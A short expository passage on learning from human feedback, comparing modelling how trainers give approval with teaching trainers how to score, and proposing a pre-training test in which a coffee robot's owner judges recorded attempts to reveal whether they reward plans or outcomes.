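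Modelling seems better when trainers agree about which actions are good but show their approval differently, for example by staying silent or using only part of a scale. Teaching seems better when a trainer's scores measure something the robot can't easily learn from, as may have happened with the correct cards in Set. A designer could also avoid that problem by asking for two scores, one for the cards and one for the rules.

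Neither approach accounts for accidents. The course for novices did not include a move that went wrong by chance, and the model of silence has no separate term for bad luck. A short test before training could help with both. The coffee robot's owner could judge a dozen recorded attempts with the robot's plan displayed, including good plans that ended in a spill and bad ones that ended well. The owner's presses and silences would show whether they judge the plan or the result. The designer could then decide whether to explain the task again or adjust the algorithm.
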